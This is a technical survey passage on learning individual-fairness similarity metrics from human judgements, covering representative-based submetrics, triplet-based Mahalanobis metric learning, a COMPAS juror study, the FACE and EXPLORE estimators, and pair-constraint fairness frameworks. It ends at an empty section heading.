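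Network researchers had already met the same problem. Measuring the delay between every two machines on the Internet costs too much, so they measure delays from a few machines called beacons and infer the rest. Kleinberg, Slivkins and Wexler (2004), in *Triangulation and Embedding using Small Sets of Beacons*, observe that the triangle inequality gives two limits on an unmeasured distance:

$$\max_{b} |d(u,b) - d(v,b)| \;\le\; d(u,v) \;\le\; \min_{b}\,\bigl(d(u,b) + d(v,b)\bigr).$$

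The lower limit is Ilvento's largest estimate. Without further assumptions about the metric, these are the tightest limits possible from the same measurements. The upper limit is no use for fairness because it can overestimate distances. Measured from D, it is 0.40 for A and C, which happens to be right, but 0.45 for A and B, which are only 0.10 apart.

The lower limit is also harder to make accurate. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in any metric, a fixed number of random beacons brings the upper limit within three times the true distance for nearly all pairs. There is no such guarantee for the lower limit. If everyone is at distance 1 from everyone else, the lower limit is zero for every pair that doesn't include a beacon. A judge who thought each applicant was unusual in a different way might have a metric close to this, and representatives would then provide little information.

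### How many representatives are enough

A representative preserves distances well for people nearby. If $u$ is within $\gamma$ of $r$, the triangle inequality gives $d(r, v) \ge d(u, v) - d(r, u)$, and it follows that

$$d(u, v) - d_r(u, v) \le 2\,d(r, u) \le 2\gamma.$$

Every distance involving $u$ therefore shrinks by at most $2\gamma$. B is 0.10 from A, so using A as the representative can reduce any of B's distances by at most 0.20. The actual reduction here is 0.05.

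Ilvento describes a population by two properties, density and diffusion, that determine how well random representatives will work. A metric is $(\gamma, a, b)$-dense if a share $a$ of people each have at least a share $b$ of the population within distance $\gamma$. Having more close neighbours makes it more likely that a random representative lands near a given person. A metric is $(p, \zeta)$-diffuse if a share $p$ of pairs are at least $\zeta$ apart. Pairs that are far apart can lose $2\gamma$ and still keep most of their distance. A pair keeps at least a fraction $c$ of its distance after losing $2\gamma$ if it started at least $2\gamma/(1-c)$ apart.

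Her bound says that

$$\frac{1}{b} \ln \frac{1}{b\delta}$$

random representatives are enough, with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The argument starts from neighbourhoods that each hold a share $b$ of the population. At most $1/b$ of them can be separate from one another, and $m$ random draws all miss a given one with probability $(1-b)^m$, which is at most $e^{-bm}$. The bound chooses $m$ so that the chance of missing any of them is below $\delta$. Neighbourhoods that overlap add a complication, because someone's own neighbourhood may contain no representative while an overlapping one does. That representative can be up to $3\gamma$ away, so distances may shrink by $6\gamma$, and pairs must start at least $6\gamma/(1-c)$ apart. If a share $p$ of pairs do, at least $p - (1-a)^2$ of all pairs keep a fraction $c$ of their distance.

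Ilvento illustrates the definitions with a set of points in a square of side 1. About 31% of the points have at least 4% of the others within 0.1, and 88% of pairs are at least 0.4 apart. If every point had a representative within 0.1, those 88% of pairs would keep at least half their distance. For random representatives, $b = 0.04$ and $\delta = 0.05$ give $25 \ln 500$, or about 155, representatives. But with $\gamma = 0.1$ and $c = 0.5$, the guarantee requires pairs to be $0.6/0.5 = 1.2$ apart. Distances in Ilvento's model cannot exceed 1, so the guarantee covers no pairs for these values. Even if every pair were far enough apart, it would cover only about 52% of them, because the bound subtracts $(1 - 0.31)^2$, or about 48%.

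In the square, 155 random representatives might still work well, because most points would probably have one nearby. Ilvento calls her bounds conservative and says she wanted to show that good results are possible, not to find the best numbers. The proof assumes that all the pairs it does not cover are among those far apart, and it ignores the distances that representatives preserve exactly. She suggests getting a better estimate by measuring on a sample how many pairs are both far apart and close to a representative.

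The bound is informative for populations that form tight clusters. Suppose there are 20 equal-sized clusters, with people in the same cluster within 0.02 of each other and people in different clusters at least 0.24 apart. Then $a = 1$, $b = 0.05$ and $p = 0.95$, and about 120 random representatives guarantee that 95% of pairs keep half their distance. Twenty would be enough if the researcher could pick one from each cluster.

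With 155 representatives, sorting 1,000 people separately for each one could take about 1.4 million triplets, nearly three times the number of pairs. At a minute per answer, that is over eleven years of full-time work. The method replaces hard questions with easier ones, but it doesn't reduce the number of questions for a population of this size.

Ilvento shows that merging the sorted lists reduces the number of distance questions. Using quad questions, such as whether B is further from A than D is from C, the judge can sort all person-representative pairs into one list and then label that list once. The number of distance questions then grows logarithmically with the number of representatives instead of linearly. In the example, however, merging 155 lists of 1,000 people would take over a million quad questions to avoid several thousand distance questions, which is worthwhile only if numerical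 answers are extremely hard to get.

A researcher can do better by choosing representatives deliberately. Ilvento suggests skipping candidates who are very close to existing representatives, or repeatedly choosing whoever seems likely to cover the most new people. She warns that such choices rely on incomplete distances and may turn out badly, though a researcher could first check a candidate with a few quads.

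Knowing the metric's form would help even more. If it were ordinary distance on a flat map, people's distances to three representatives who are not in a straight line would determine their positions. The researcher could then calculate every distance without knowing what the map's two directions represent. Ilvento thinks simple structures of this kind are more likely than they seem, because a judge may reduce a long application to a couple of qualities. Kleinberg and colleagues offer some support by proving that in low-dimensional metrics a fixed number of beacons gives accurate upper and lower limits for nearly all pairs, however many points there are. But if the upper limit may exceed the lower by 50%, each extra dimension multiplies their bound on the number of beacons by 16. The map method is also less safe, because it can overstate distances if the judge's metric isn't flat.

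### People the judge has never seen

So far the judge has had to place every person relative to every representative. A lender also needs distances for next year's applicants. Ilvento obtains them from threshold functions, each of which records whether a person is within a certain distance $t$ of a representative:

$$T_t^r(u) = 1 \text{ if } d(r, u) \le t, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The labelled lists show which people fall on each side of every threshold, so a standard learning algorithm can use them to train one classifier per threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and a new applicant, E, is 0.45 from A. Ten accurate classifiers would put E outside the first five thresholds and inside the rest, which rounds the distance down to 0.4. If the classifier for 0.1 wrongly put E inside, the classifiers would conflict, but Ilvento's rule chooses the distance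 that agrees with the most classifiers, which is still 0.4. Repeating this for every applicant and representative, and keeping the largest difference between each pair of applicants' distances to the same representative, gives a submetric for people the judge has never assessed.

The method assumes that these thresholds are learnable. Each representative must have a fixed set of thresholds, and each threshold must have an efficient algorithm that can learn it to any desired accuracy given enough examples, whatever distribution of people they are drawn from. The data can describe people in any way, but the assumption fails if they omit something that affected the judge's answers. The largest gap between neighbouring thresholds becomes the permitted error $\alpha$. Ilvento expects learnable thresholds to be unevenly spaced in practice, so one wide gap could determine the error for the whole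 metric.

The threshold classifiers must be very accurate. To limit both the share of bad pairs and the chance of failure to 5%, with $b = 0.04$ and ten thresholds, the algorithm uses 173 representatives and trains 1,730 classifiers. It divides the permitted error among them, so each may misclassify only about one person in 69,000. Confirming an error rate that low would take judgements about tens of thousands of people. This requirement is a worst case, because the proof treats one mistake by any classifier as a failure, even when the other classifiers' outputs would outweigh it. Any other method that predicts distances from representatives accurately enough could replace these classifiers.

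The guarantee for new people is also weaker. The estimate may exceed the true distance by more than $\alpha$ for a small share of pairs, and the theorem does not specify which pairs. Among 1,000 applicants, 5% of pairs is about 25,000, enough to include every pair involving some 25 people. Those 25 could lose all their protection even if the estimate looked accurate on average. Ilvento raises the related concern that a lender that wants to discriminate could use many small errors to move a whole group away from comparable applicants. A few large errors scattered across the population would be harder to exploit.

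In *Abstracting Fairness*, Dwork and colleagues suggest another use for the threshold method. Several experts with different tolerances for unfairness would yield several of the paper's 0-or-1 metrics, each marking which pairs are further apart than some threshold. Ilvento's procedure could combine these into a graded metric.

### When the metric contradicts the judge

A submetric can stay within every limit the judge set and still order similarities differently than she does. With D as the only representative, A and C are 0.10 apart and A and D are 0.25 apart, so A appears more similar to C. The judge considers A more similar to D, since her distances are 0.40 from A to C and 0.25 from A to D. The lender could now approve A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.50, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.25. These probabilities satisfy both the submetric and the judge's true metric, but they rank C above D, even though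 she considers C the weakest applicant.

Ilvento replies that this does not violate individual fairness as Dwork and colleagues defined it, because the definition only limits how differently the lender may treat two people. She adds that the submetric will still agree with the judge's comparisons if it preserves enough of the original distances. For instance, if no distance shrinks by more than $2\gamma$, a comparison can reverse only when the two true distances differ by $2\gamma$ or less. Using A and C as representatives removes the conflict in the example.

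Ilvento still finds the possibility uncomfortable, but it is hard to require decisions to preserve the judge's comparisons. If three people are equally far apart, a yes-or-no decision must give at least two of them the same result, so it can't keep all three distances equal unless it treats all three people alike. Approval probabilities have the same problem, because three different numbers can't all be the same distance from one another. Ilvento leaves open whether the definition of individual fairness should include such comparisons, and for which kinds of decision.

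## Fitting a weighted distance to noisy comparisons

Ilvento's method assumes nothing about the form of the judge's metric but needs answers without errors. The statistical approach assumes that the metric is a Mahalanobis distance, allows for some wrong answers, and looks for the matrix of weights that best explains all the answers together.

Even one triplet restricts the weights. Suppose a judge decides which of two loan applicants, A or B, is more similar to a third, C. A earns 30,000 dollars more than C, B has two more years of clean repayment history than C, and all three are otherwise identical. With weight $a$ on income in tens of thousands of dollars and $b$ on clean years, the squared distances from C are $9a$ for A and $4b$ for B. If the judge finds A more similar, then $9a < 4b$, so $b$ must be more than 2.25 times $a$. If she switches to B when the income difference rises to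 50,000 dollars, then $4b < 25a$, so $b$ must be less than 6.25 times $a$.

Each further triplet adds an inequality of this kind, linear in the entries of the matrix regardless of the number of features. A matrix for 20 features has 210 separate entries, far fewer than the 499,500 distances among 1,000 applicants. The fitted matrix also gives distances for next year's applicants without asking people any more questions.

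Noisy answers eventually contradict one another, and then no matrix satisfies every inequality. Researchers so attach a penalty, called a loss, to each answer and minimise the average. Jain, Mason and Nowak (2017), in *Learning Low-Dimensional Metrics*, analyse losses that depend on $g$, the squared distance to the person the judge rejected minus the squared distance to the person she chose. The hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - g)$, is zero once the matrix matches the answer by a margin of at least 1. The logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-g})$, keeps falling as $g$ grows. Both are convex in the entries of the matrix, so a search cannot get stuck at a second-best solution. Jain and colleagues also cap the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues, which favours matrices that use only a few combinations of features.

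### What the formula cannot represent

A Mahalanobis distance depends only on the differences between two people's features, so it cannot represent a feature that matters only by whether it passes a cut-off. Suppose a judge cares whether an applicant earns the 30,000 dollars a year needed to cover the repayments. She considers incomes of 29,000 and 31,000 dollars very different, and incomes of 31,000 and 60,000 dollars much the same. Under any weight on income, the second pair is 14.5 times as far apart as the first. The distance also cannot represent a feature that matters only for some people, as when a judge considers a short credit history a bad sign at age 50 but not at 20.

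A researcher who suspects the cut-off can add a feature that is 1 for incomes of at least 30,000 dollars and 0 otherwise, and give it a large weight. But someone has to think of that feature, because the fitting procedure returns its best matrix even if no matrix describes the judge well.

*Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* argues that people's similarity judgements are unlikely to follow a simple formula like this one, and may not fit any metric. A less drastic response is to keep the metric but make it more flexible. Tatli, Chen and colleagues (2025) do this with kernels in *Metric Learning in an RKHS*. The kernels in effect replace the original features with a much larger set of functions of them, such as squares and products, before a Mahalanobis distance is fitted. In one simulation, they placed points along a spiral and defined the true distance as the length of the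 path along the curve, so points on neighbouring turns were close in a straight line but far apart by the true distance. Three of the nonlinear kernels predicted the simulated answers better than the linear version.

A nonlinear kernel also did best on real answers, about 190,000 triplets in which online workers compared pictures of 100 foods. This is weaker evidence against the linear form than it seems, because Tatli and colleagues had compressed each picture to two numbers before fitting, so a linear metric had very little to weight.

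### A metric from ratings of defendants

Wang and colleagues fitted Mahalanobis distances to the judgements of real people. They used ProPublica's records of 7,214 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The records include scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending to help US judges decide on bail. They recruited 29 Americans who said they had served on a jury through the site Prolific, and showed them all the same 200 defendants. The survey took 71 minutes on average, and they paid participants a base fee of £8.50. They excluded anyone who failed the attention checks or finished in under 45 minutes, which left 20 participants.

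Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely each defendant was to commit another crime within two years. They also said whether the defendant should get bail and how confident they were in that decision. The researchers then turned the ratings into comparisons for three learning methods:

- Large Margin Nearest Neighbor treats each rating as a category. It looks for a matrix that surrounds each defendant with others from the same category and keeps the rest out.
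- Mahalanobis Metric for Clustering counts two defendants as similar if their ratings are equal and as dissimilar otherwise. It spreads the dissimilar pairs apart while keeping the similar ones close.
- Least Squared-residual Metric Learning works from triplets, so it can use the fact that a rating of 2 is closer to 3 than to 5. The other two methods lose this information.

The two baselines were not learned from judgements. One was Euclidean distance, which weights all features equally, and the other used the inverse of the features' covariance matrix, which corrects for correlated features. In each of ten rounds, the researchers fitted the metrics to 140 randomly chosen defendants and tested them on the other 60.

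The learned metrics were clearly better than the baselines at correctly ordering triplets of unseen defendants, but only slightly better when used to predict a defendant's rating from his or her five nearest neighbours. Wang and colleagues show these results in a chart without giving the numbers.

The paper does report results for a related test, in which the triplet method learned from the COMPAS tool's ten-point scores instead of people's ratings. Euclidean distance put 40% of triplets in the wrong order, and the learned metric put 38% or 39% in the wrong order, depending on a setting. Guessing would get about half wrong. The gap was widest when the test kept only triplets in which the two candidates' scores were more than four points apart, with error rates of 35% for Euclidean distance and 30% or 31% for the learned metric. The paper calls this a large margin, but each figure in that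 comparison has a spread of three to five percentage points.

Wang and colleagues assume that people's judgements encode the fairness metric they hold. The survey, however, asked participants for predictions. They gained ten cents for each bail decision that matched what the defendant went on to do, and lost ten cents for each that did not. A participant who thought it unfair to jail people for crimes they might commit would have lost money by acting on that view.

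The bail decisions themselves show that perceived risk and preferred treatment can come apart.

| Rated likelihood of reoffending | Granted bail, average | Least lenient participant | Most lenient participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely unlikely | 99.6% | 96.8% | 100% |
| Unlikely | 96.6% | 77.9% | 100% |
| Neither | 84.7% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Likely | 43.1% | 0% | 95.6% |
| Extremely likely | 18.9% | 0% | 76.5% |

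Two participants could agree that a defendant was likely to reoffend and still disagree about bail. Individual participants also made different bail decisions for defendants they rated equally likely to reoffend. The most lenient participant granted bail to 76.5% of the defendants he or she rated extremely likely to reoffend and refused the rest. Those defendants may have differed in risk in ways that a five-point scale was too coarse to show, or the participant may have cared about something other than risk.

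The fitted metric therefore measures perceived risk. Even if people who pose equal risk should be treated equally, it works as a fairness metric only if these participants judged risk without prejudice. If they rated Black defendants as riskier than white defendants with the same record, a metric that predicted their ratings well would place such defendants apart and permit treating them differently.

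### Learning from comparable people

Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) use simpler information than triplets or ratings in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*. They call two people comparable if they differ only in ways that are irrelevant to the task, and offer one estimator for groups of comparable people and another for pairs. Both estimators apply to an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network or similar system computes for each case.

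FACE, the group estimator, assumes that whatever varies within a comparable group is mostly irrelevant. It subtracts the group's average from each member, finds the few directions in which the members still vary most, and gives those directions zero weight. Suppose a group of borrowers have almost identical repayment records but very different postcodes and first languages. FACE would remove the postcode and language directions, so two applicants who differed only in these would be at distance zero. All other directions keep a weight of 1, so FACE can identify which differences to ignore, but it cannot determine whether a year of clean repayments should count for more than 10,000 dollars of income.

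The guarantee for FACE depends on how clean the groups are. Let $q$ be the smallest variation along the irrelevant directions divided by the largest variation from everything else. The bound on the matrix's error has one term that shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of examples $n$ grows, and a fixed term, $1/(q-1)$, that collecting more groups of the same quality would not reduce. The fixed term is 0.25 when $q = 5$ and 1 when $q = 2$. A bound of 1 guarantees nothing, because two matrices of this kind never differ by more than 1.

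EXPLORE, the estimator for pairs, uses yes-or-no answers to pair questions. It assumes that a judge calls two people comparable with probability

$$\frac{2}{1 + e^{d^2}},$$

where $d$ is their Mahalanobis distance. The probability is 1 at distance zero, about 0.54 when $d^2 = 1$ and about 0.24 when $d^2 = 2$. EXPLORE picks the matrix that makes the observed answers most probable, a problem with no inferior local solutions. It needs pairs of both kinds, since a matrix of zeros would explain any number of yeses perfectly. In return it estimates every weight, and under the assumed formula its error also falls like $1/\sqrt{n}$. The formula also supplies a unit, because it puts the point at which a judge is equally likely to say yes or no at a distance of about 1.05, however strict or lenient the judge is.

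Mukherjee and colleagues recommend FACE when people can supply large, uniform groups, since one such group carries more information than separate pairs. They recommend EXPLORE when people disagree about who is comparable, because it does not require the pairs to be uniform.

Their first experiment concerned word embeddings, in which earlier researchers had found racial and gender bias. For FACE, they treated 1,200 popular New York baby names as one comparable group, reasoning that a task such as screening CVs should treat all names alike. For EXPLORE, they used 50,000 pairs of these names as comparable pairs and 50,000 pairs of one positive and one negative word as incomparable pairs. They then ran ten standard tests of association. Both estimators preserved the three harmless associations, such as flowers being more pleasant than insects. Of the seven unwanted associations, EXPLORE and the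 version of FACE that removed 50 directions each made five statistically undetectable. In one test of whether European-American names sit closer to pleasant words than African-American names do, the effect size fell from 1.36 under ordinary distance to 0.62 with EXPLORE and 0.33 with that version of FACE. The link between male terms and mathematics remained under both, perhaps because a list of names contains little information about it.

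The second experiment used census data on 48,842 people to predict who earns more than $50,000. Mukherjee and colleagues labelled a man and a woman comparable if they were in the same income group, and any two people in different income groups incomparable. They fitted EXPLORE to these pairs, separately removed the direction that best predicted gender, and trained a classifier to be fair under the resulting metric. Its predictions stayed the same for 96.6% of people when only the recorded marital relationship changed, compared with 84.8% for an ordinary classifier. Balanced accuracy, which weights both income groups equally, fell from 82.9% to 79.4%.

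The paper presents EXPLORE as a way to learn from human feedback, but its two experiments took their labels from a list of names and a column of incomes instead of human judgements of pairs. The income labels can reflect unfair pay. If an employer underpays a woman so that she earns 48,000 dollars while a man in the same job earns 52,000, the labels make them incomparable, even though a fairness metric ought to protect her.

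### Triplets under the Bradley–Terry model

Olson and colleagues fit the matrix to triplets alone and prove that a specific algorithm gets close to the correct matrix. Under their Bradley–Terry model, if A is at squared distance 1 from B and 2 from C, a judge says B is closer with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Squared distances of 1 and 4 raise this to 95%, while 1 and 1.1 lower it to 52%. Squared distances of 9 and 10 also give 73%, so the model assumes that people distinguish two distant cases as well as two nearby ones if the squared distances differ by the same amount.

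The best matrix is the one that makes the collected answers most probable. Finding it means minimising the average logistic loss over the set $S$ of triplets,

$$L(M) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{t \in S} \log\left(1 + e^{-g_t(M)}\right),$$

where $g_t(M)$ is the value of $g$ that the matrix $M$ gives for triplet $t$. An answer that fits the matrix with $g = 1$ adds 0.31 to the sum, and the opposite answer adds 1.31.

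Olson and colleagues assume that only a few combinations of features matter, so they write $M = WW^{\top}$, where $W$ has one column per combination, and search over $W$ instead of $M$. With 20 features and three combinations, $W$ has 60 entries, and the distance between two people is the Euclidean distance between their scores on the three combinations. The loss is convex in $M$ but not in $W$.

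A case with a single feature shows why. There $M = w^2$, so $w = 0.2$ and $w = -0.2$ give identical distances and fit the answers equally well. The point halfway between them, $w = 0$, fits worse because it puts everyone at distance zero and makes every predicted answer a coin toss. The loss therefore has two minima with a local maximum between them. Gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, would never move if it started at $w = 0$, because the gradient there is zero. With several columns, every rotation of $W$ gives the same distances, so there are infinitely many equally good solutions and more places where progress can stall.

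The algorithm therefore begins with a rough estimate that lands near a good solution, in three stages:

1. For each person, estimate how far away everyone else is. The algorithm sets up a random walk among the others that tends to move towards whoever the judge called more distant. If B and C are at squared distances 1 and 2 from A, a walk between them spends about 27% of its time at B and 73% at C. The logarithm of the ratio of these shares is 1, the difference between the squared distances.
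2. Remove the unknown constant. The walks give each person's squared distances to others only up to an added constant, which drops out when the algorithm subtracts the averages of the rows and columns.
3. Find the matrix $W$ that best reproduces the resulting table from people's features. This is an eigenvector problem, which is why the authors call the start spectral, and standard software solves it directly.

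Near a good solution the loss curves upwards in every direction except along the harmless rotations. Olson and colleagues prove that the rough estimate falls inside this region when there are enough people, and that each step of gradient descent then cuts the remaining error by at least a fixed proportion, down to a small floor. With $n$ people and $T$ steps, the final estimate satisfies

$$\|\hat{M} - M\| \lesssim e^{-T} + \frac{1}{n},$$

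where $\lesssim$ hides a constant that does not depend on $n$ or $T$. The first term soon becomes negligible, so the number of people determines the accuracy.

The bound holds if judges follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the true metric is a Mahalanobis distance that uses few combinations of features. The features must come from a distribution without too many extreme values, and the distances between people must not all be nearly the same. Each possible triplet must also have a fixed chance of being asked, so the number of answers grows with the cube of the number of people.

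A small error in the matrix can still matter for fairness. If two applicants differ only by one unit in an irrelevant feature, their true distance is zero, and any error is an overestimate because distances cannot be negative. An error of 0.01 in the squared distance gives an estimated distance of 0.1, which allows the lender to approve one applicant ten percentage points more often than the other. The estimate is not a submetric in Ilvento's sense unless someone subtracts a suitable margin.

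Olson and colleagues tested the algorithm using only simulated answers. They took features from artificial data and from five real datasets, covering employment, house moves, credit card default, diabetes and crime. For each dataset they drew a random matrix with three combinations of features, treated it as the true metric, and generated answers from the Bradley–Terry model. With 120 simulated people, this produced about 840,000 answers. The estimate approached the true matrix within 200 steps in every setting. The experiments confirm that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but they don't test whether doctors or loan officers answer as the model assumes.

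The researchers also trained neural networks to be fair under the estimated metric and measured their fairness under the true one. For their preferred measure, they moved each person to a nearby point where the classifier does worse and averaged the increase in loss. The values under the two metrics differed by less than 1% in 13 of 14 settings and by 6% in the other.

However, the original definition of individual fairness applies to every pair, and the largest ratio of treatment gap to distance was much less stable. On the credit card data it was 2.47 under the estimated metric, 160% higher than the 0.95 under the true one. In one artificial setting the estimate was 13.6 and the true value 26.1, so an auditor who relied on the estimate would have underestimated the worst violation by about half. Olson and colleagues reply that a maximum over many pairs is erratic because a tiny error in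 a tiny distance can change it greatly. That is true, but the applicants in the worst pair could still complain that they were treated unfairly.

### How decisiveness sets the scale

The size of the fitted distances comes from the noise in the answers. A more general version of the model gives the expected answer with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\rho g}},$$

where $\rho$ measures how decisive the judge is. Tatli and colleagues vary this number in their simulations to make the answers more or less noisy. The answers depend only on $\rho$ multiplied by the matrix, so no quantity of triplets can separate the two. Olson and colleagues in effect set $\rho = 1$ for everyone.

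With squared distances of 1 and 2, a judge with $\rho = 1$ gives the expected answer 73% of the time, and a judge with $\rho = 4$ gives it 98% of the time. Even if both judges hold the same metric, the fit accounts for the second judge's more consistent answers by multiplying every squared distance by four, which doubles her fitted distances.

This method works worst when the judge never makes a mistake. If a matrix agrees with all her answers, each doubling of it makes those answers more probable, so the likelihood has no maximum. The distances grow until the algorithm stops or reaches a limit the researcher has set. With the ideal judge of Ilvento's theory, the method would therefore produce distances so large that the metric permits almost anything.

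Jain and colleagues distinguish predicting triplets from recovering the true matrix, and prove that recovery is possible only when the researcher knows the formula linking distances to answers, including $\rho$. *Perceptual adjustment queries and an inverted measurement paradigm for low-rank metric learning* (2023) avoids the issue by putting every estimated matrix on the same scale before comparing it with the true one. Rescaling is reasonable when researchers want to know which features matter, but a lender also needs the original scale, which has to come from a few distance questions or from a tolerance such as Shah's.

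### Checking a metric when the true one is unknown

With real judges, there is no true matrix to compare the fitted one with. The usual substitute is to hold back some answers, fit the metric to the rest, and count how many of the held-back answers it predicts. *AlignFace* (2026), which trains a measure of facial similarity on people's triplet choices, reports agreement with those choices alongside the scores of random guessing and rival measures. A fairness metric needs the same comparisons, including one with plain Euclidean distance, which weights all features equally, because a metric that can't beat equal weights has learned nothing useful from the judges.

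If the same applicants appear in both the training and test triplets, a flexible metric can do well by fitting those particular people, and the test may not show how well it works for others. Wang and colleagues avoided this by splitting the data by defendant rather than by comparison. Tatli and colleagues left 20 randomly chosen foods out of training, so some tests involved foods new to the metric. A lender that wants distances for future applicants should split by person too.

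The score should also be compared with the highest score the judge's noise allows. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the loan judge whose distances run from 0.10 to 0.40 gives the expected answer only about 54% of the time, so even her true metric would correctly predict only about 54% of new answers. A researcher might reject it as barely better than guessing. Checking the predicted probabilities avoids this mistake. When the fitted model gives the expected answer a 73% chance, that answer should occur about 73% of the time. If it occurs 90% of the time, the model has the wrong formula or the wrong scale for this judge.

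Average scores can hide errors on the comparisons that matter most for fairness. The Lipschitz condition is strictest for people who are nearly alike, but most random triplets compare people who are not. When Wang and colleagues restricted their test on COMPAS scores to candidates whose scores were more than six points apart, the learned metric's error rate fell from 38% or 39% to 29% because the questions were easier, not because the metric had improved. Reporting results separately for close pairs would show whether the metric works for the people who most need its protection.

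A matrix can predict judges' answers well and still have the wrong weights. Suppose race and postcode are closely linked among a lender's applicants. A matrix that puts weight on race and one that puts it on postcode would predict almost the same answers, but only the second would assign distance zero to two applicants who differ solely in race. The recovery bound of Jain and colleagues reflects this by becoming very loose when one feature nearly duplicates another. Asking judges about invented profiles that differ in race but share a postcode would distinguish the two matrices, whereas more triplets about real applicants might not.

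Held-back triplets cannot test the unit of distance, because judges' answers to them reveal only the product of distance and decisiveness. To test the unit, a researcher could use the metric to calculate the largest gap in approval probability it allows for each of several new pairs, show judges gaps slightly above and below that limit, and see whether they accept the smaller gaps and reject the larger ones.

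## Enforcing judged pairs without learning a metric

A similarity metric is only a step towards a fair classifier, and every method of learning one adds assumptions about the metric's form, the judges' errors or both. Some researchers skip this step by collecting judgements about particular pairs of people and requiring the classifier to respect those judgements.

The best argument for enforcing judged pairs directly is that the combined judgements may not fit any metric, even when each judge is consistent. Suppose three loan officers consider applicants F, G and H. The first puts F and G at distance 0 and H at 0.4 from both. The second puts G and H at 0 and F at 0.4 from both. The third puts all three at 0. Each officer's distances satisfy the triangle inequality. But if the lender takes the median for each pair, F and G are at 0, G and H are at 0, and F and H are at 0.4, which violates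 it. Fitting a metric to these values means overruling the majority on at least one pair. A classifier needs only a decision for each applicant, although if it treats F and G alike and G and H alike, it will also treat F and H alike.

Jung and colleagues, who released their framework in 2019 and published it in 2021, do not assume that the judged pairs fit a metric. Researchers can rarely write down an accurate rule for a complicated decision, so they use machine learning to derive the rule from examples. Jung and colleagues propose to derive fairness constraints in the same way. They also doubt that researchers should be the ones to define fairness. They want judges to be able to express any view of it, not just vote on existing definitions, and to do so without understanding the algorithm.

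### Pair constraints with two allowances

In this framework, each judge answers the four-option question about ordered treatment. Every answer except "no constraint" becomes a pair constraint, which is a restriction on the classifier's approval probabilities. "The same" counts as two constraints, one in each direction. Each constraint's weight is the share of judges who endorse it.

Judges are asked about outcomes, but the constraint applies only to probabilities. If a judge wanted C and D treated the same, a lender that approves each with probability 0.5 satisfies the constraint, yet it may approve one and refuse the other. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that this relaxes the judge's requirement.

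A large panel will rarely leave room for a useful classifier that satisfies every constraint exactly, so the framework has two allowances. The first, $\gamma$, is a gap in approval probability that never counts as a violation. The second, $\eta$, limits the average excess beyond $\gamma$. Let $p_i$ be the approval probability of person $i$, let $w_{ij}$ be the share of judges who want $j$ treated at least as well as $i$, and let $m$ be the number of ordered pairs the judges considered. The task is to find the randomised classifier with the fewest errors on past records, subject to

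$$p_i - p_j \le \gamma + e_{ij} \ \text{ for every ordered pair}, \qquad \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, e_{ij} \le \eta,$$

where $e_{ij} \ge 0$ is the excess for that pair. A classifier that gives everyone the same answer always meets these conditions, so a solution exists however much the judges disagree.

Suppose ten loan officers judge all six pairs among applicants A, B, C and D, which makes twelve ordered pairs. The lender approves the four with probabilities 0.70, 0.65, 0.20 and 0.45. Six officers want C and D treated the same, three want A and D treated the same, and the lender already satisfies all the officers' other answers. With $\gamma = 0.10$, two constraints have an excess.

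| Constraint | Share of officers | Gap | Excess | Weighted excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C at least as well as D | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.090 |
| D at least as well as A | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.045 |

The weighted excesses add up to 0.135, and dividing by twelve gives about 0.011, so the lender fails if $\eta = 0.010$. It could comply by raising C's probability from 0.20 to 0.225, or by lowering A's from 0.70 to 0.65. The change to A must be twice as large because only half as many officers endorse the constraint on A and D.

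Setting $\eta = 0$ removes this effect. A constraint that even one judge endorses may then have no excess, so a single officer's answer restricts the lender as strictly as a unanimous one. Whether judges should count equally is a separate ethical question.

### A game between a learner and a price-setter

Solving this problem directly is impractical with thousands of people, because each ordered pair can add a constraint. Jung and colleagues turn it into a repeated game between a learner, which chooses classifiers, and an opponent, which sets the penalty for breaking each constraint.

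In each round, the opponent sets a penalty weight for each constraint, and the learner chooses the classifier that minimises errors plus penalties. If the learner's last classifier favoured D over C by more than the allowance, the opponent raises the weight on that constraint. This increases the penalty for approving D and reduces the penalty for approving C by the same amount. The learner then has an ordinary classification problem in which some mistakes count more than others, so it can use standard software.

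The learner may also violate a constraint by accepting an excess. The opponent penalizes that too, in proportion to the share of judges who endorse the constraint. Violating a constraint that three officers endorse carries half the penalty of violating one that six endorse. After the last round, the system makes its decisions by picking one of the learner's classifiers at random.

Jung and colleagues prove that this procedure gets as close as required to the best solution, but their bound on the number of rounds is loose. With records of 1,000 people, about 11 million rounds guarantee an error rate within 0.10 of the best possible, with each gap at most 0.10 over its limit and the average excess at most 0.01 over $\eta$. In their experiments, the procedure settled after about 1,000 rounds.

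The proof also assumes that the learner finds the best classifier in every round. This is computationally hard in the worst case even without fairness constraints, and practical software uses shortcuts that usually work. The result therefore shows that learning with pair constraints is no harder than learning without them.

### What carries over to unseen pairs

Constraints on a few thousand pairs can affect people outside those pairs because a classifier with limited flexibility cannot treat the judged people as special cases. If it scores applicants by a weighted sum of features, narrowing the gap between C's and D's scores changes the weights, which also changes everyone else's scores.

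Jung and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for the case where researchers draw people at random from a population and then draw random pairs of those people for the judges. With enough people and pairs, a classifier's average weighted excess on the judged pairs is close to its average over all pairs in the population. This holds for every classifier under consideration at once, so it holds for the one the algorithm returns. The guarantee covers new applicants, but only relative to how the same panel would have judged them.

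The guarantee limits only an average, so it does not protect any particular person. Suppose every judge wants all 1,000 applicants treated alike, and $\gamma$ is zero. A lender that refuses ten outright and approves the other 990 has an average excess of 0.0099, because only about 1% of ordered pairs consist of an approved person followed by a refused one. The lender would therefore pass with $\eta = 0.01$. The Lipschitz condition would not allow this, since it limits the gap for every pair.

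### What the students' answers cost in accuracy

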